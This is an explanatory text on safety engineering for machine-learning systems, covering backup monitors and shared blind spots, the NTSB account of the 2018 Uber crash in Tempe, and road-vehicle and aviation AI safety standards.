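Procedural safeguards cover what people do before and during a model's use. People who run prediction tools are often not specialists and can cause harm by choosing the wrong training data or testing the model badly, so Varshney and Alemzadeh want the software to guide and warn them. They also favour open data, because publishing the code is not enough when a model's behaviour also depends on its training data.

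For surgical robots, they suggest simulating rare hazards such as noisy sensors or wrong commands from a novice. These simulations can show when the team should restart the machine or finish the operation by hand. They had also searched 14 years of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration for the causes and severity of incidents with such robots. Such reports can supply some of the costs that a cost function needs, at least for accidents that have already happened.

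### What a backup is worth

Suppose a car's main system fails dangerously once per million scenes. A separate monitor brakes the car in 99% of those scenes. The rate of uncaught failures is

0.000001 × 0.01 = 0.00000001

or one per 100 million scenes. A cheap monitor that is wrong 1% of the time has improved safety a hundredfold, which would be very hard to achieve by training the main system further.

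But the 99% must be the monitor's catch rate on the main system's failures. A developer who measures it on ordinary hazards is assuming that the monitor's misses are independent of the main system's. If both rely on cameras, fog can make both miss the same hazard. Suppose the monitor misses every failure in such shared blind spots and 1% of the others.

| Share of failures in shared blind spots | Share the monitor misses | Uncaught failures |
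|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | one per 100 million scenes |
| 1% | 2% | one per 50 million |
| 10% | 10.9% | one per 9 million |
| 50% | 50.5% | one per 2 million |

If 10% of failures fall in blind spots that the model and the monitor share, the monitor reduces the failure rate about ninefold instead of a hundredfold. Even if it caught every other failure, the rate would only fall to one per 10 million. A different kind of sensor would probably help more.

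Verifying independence takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, showing that the monitor misses at most 1% of failures requires it to catch 300 out of 300. At one failure per million scenes, that means 300 million scenes, as many as it would take to test the two systems together. Staged or simulated failures can be collected faster, but they probably won't include a blind spot that nobody knows about.

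The monitor will also sometimes brake needlessly. If it does so in one scene in 1,000, then over 100 million scenes it prevents 99 of the 100 failures and brakes needlessly about 100,000 times. With the earlier costs of 10,000 for a missed pedestrian and 1 for a needless brake, it removes 990,000 from the total cost and adds 100,000. It stops being worthwhile at a false alarm rate of about 1%, or about 0.5% if half of the failures are in shared blind spots.

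Only about one in 1,000 of this monitor's alarms is real. Anyone receiving them would soon learn to ignore them, and an engineer has a strong motive to delay or suppress them.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records. The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

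| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected the woman and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switched between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as "other" and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path and began a one-second delay |
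| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Uber's test car hit the woman at 39 mph. The sensors had detected her in time, but the software never predicted that she would cross. It predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal assigned to its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Each time the class changed, it discarded the previous positions. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. It assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crossing, so it could predict that they would cross only from their previous positions, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified her as one. Uber's test drivers told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing between junctions, and the company's training course prepared them for it.

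Uber said it added the delay because it was worried that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. When avoiding a collision would take braking above 7 m/s², the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the driver could take over. It didn't alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, and by then hard braking could no longer prevent it.

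The car had about 22 metres left when the delay began. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at once would have reduced the impact speed only to the low 30s mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up. With the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph by the same calculation.

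The car, a Volvo, came with an emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians. Uber had it switch off whenever the self-driving software was on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not able to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre got a similar result on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on which braking commands should take priority, so that both systems could run together.

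The only remaining safeguard was the driver, who was streaming a television show on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and it names her distraction as the probable cause. It lists as contributing factors Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight, Arizona's lax supervision of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly under the influence of drugs.

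Uber had removed a second employee from each car about five months earlier. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely checked the recordings. The checks it did make between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 drivers breaking the phone policy.

The NTSB cites research showing that people are poor at watching automation, and worse when it seldom fails. The share of failures a human monitor catches therefore depends on how often the system fails. If an improved system fails a tenth as often, but its driver now misses half of the failures instead of a tenth, the number of uncaught failures drops by only half. Long experience without an accident can also mislead the company. Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. Even if nobody had been hurt on any of those trips, the rule of three would allow a rate as high as one serious accident per 17,000 trips.

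### What a better loss could have changed

A better training objective might have helped the software recognise the woman. Severity weights could have penalised mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle more heavily, and more training examples of people pushing bicycles at night could have made the right label easier to learn. If the software had then kept the label "pedestrian", it could have predicted her path from her movement, which could conceivably have prevented her death.

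A different loss for the classifier would have left the other weaknesses in place. Volvo's automatic braking was switched off, and the operator was not watching the road. The system was also designed to discard an object's history whenever its label changed, which made every unstable classification more dangerous.

The delay deals with costs in the decision rule rather than in training. Suppose a needless emergency stop is 100 times as bad as ordinary needless braking, because another car may run into the back of the test car. Elkan's formula then gives a threshold of about 1%, provided that braking would prevent the harm. A fixed delay ignores the probability that the hazard is real and the harm at stake. Uber gradually removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though with a new top testing speed of 25 mph.

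Uber also simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. The new version recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. Uber had changed several things by then, including path prediction, so the simulation can't show how much the improved recognition contributed.

### Standards for road vehicles

The Uber car reported no sensor or system faults that night. Among car safety standards, ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with cases like this one, where a function is inadequate even though everything works as designed. ISO 21448 applies where safety depends on using sensors and algorithms to perceive the surroundings, as in emergency braking and automated driving.

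ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI components. It sets no universal pass mark. Its introduction explains that AI applications vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low danger. Developers instead build an assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable danger. The specification covers:

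- safety requirements for the AI component
- a safety analysis of the data sets
- design measures that limit errors or their effects
- tests of the component and of the larger system
- data collection on the road, periodic review of the argument, and fresh approval after retraining

A measured failure rate can be part of that argument but can't replace it. All About Industries, a trade publication, gives the example of a pedestrian detector with 99.9% accuracy, whose developer would have to find out which cases make up the other 0.1%.

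This is close to what Varshney and Alemzadeh asked for, but a lot depends on who judges the argument. ISO standards are voluntary in themselves, and the specification leaves analysing the vehicle's hazards to other standards. ISO now lists the specification as due for revision, and in March 2026 it abandoned a proposal for a second part on general requirements.

### Guidance for aviation

Aviation has traditionally been stricter, but its guidance for machine learning is less complete. To certify ordinary aircraft software, engineers trace every function to a written requirement and test how the software responds to equipment failures and invalid inputs. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) explains that this process is hard to apply to a trained model because the model's behaviour comes mainly from data rather than written instructions. It lists seven challenges,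 including specifying what the model should do, showing that the data are representative, and verifying the result.

High accuracy is not enough for certification, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*. Engineers must also establish the model's limits, including how it behaves in rare weather or with incomplete sensor data, and show that those limits don't create unacceptable danger. European guidance uses the idea of an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. Uber also set such limits, keeping its cars to mapped routes and out of heavy rain and snow, but it let them drive at night.

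The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed rules on AI in November 2025. EASA describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that they cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. As of September 2026, the agency had not published its responses to comments or a planned second proposal for particular areas of aviation.

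The main technical standard, ED-324, is also late. It will provide guidelines for developing and assuring aircraft systems that contain machine learning. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and the European Organisation for Civil Aviation Equipment (EUROCAE), formed in 2019 and is writing it. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development, and EUROCAE has since moved the target to 31 December 2026.
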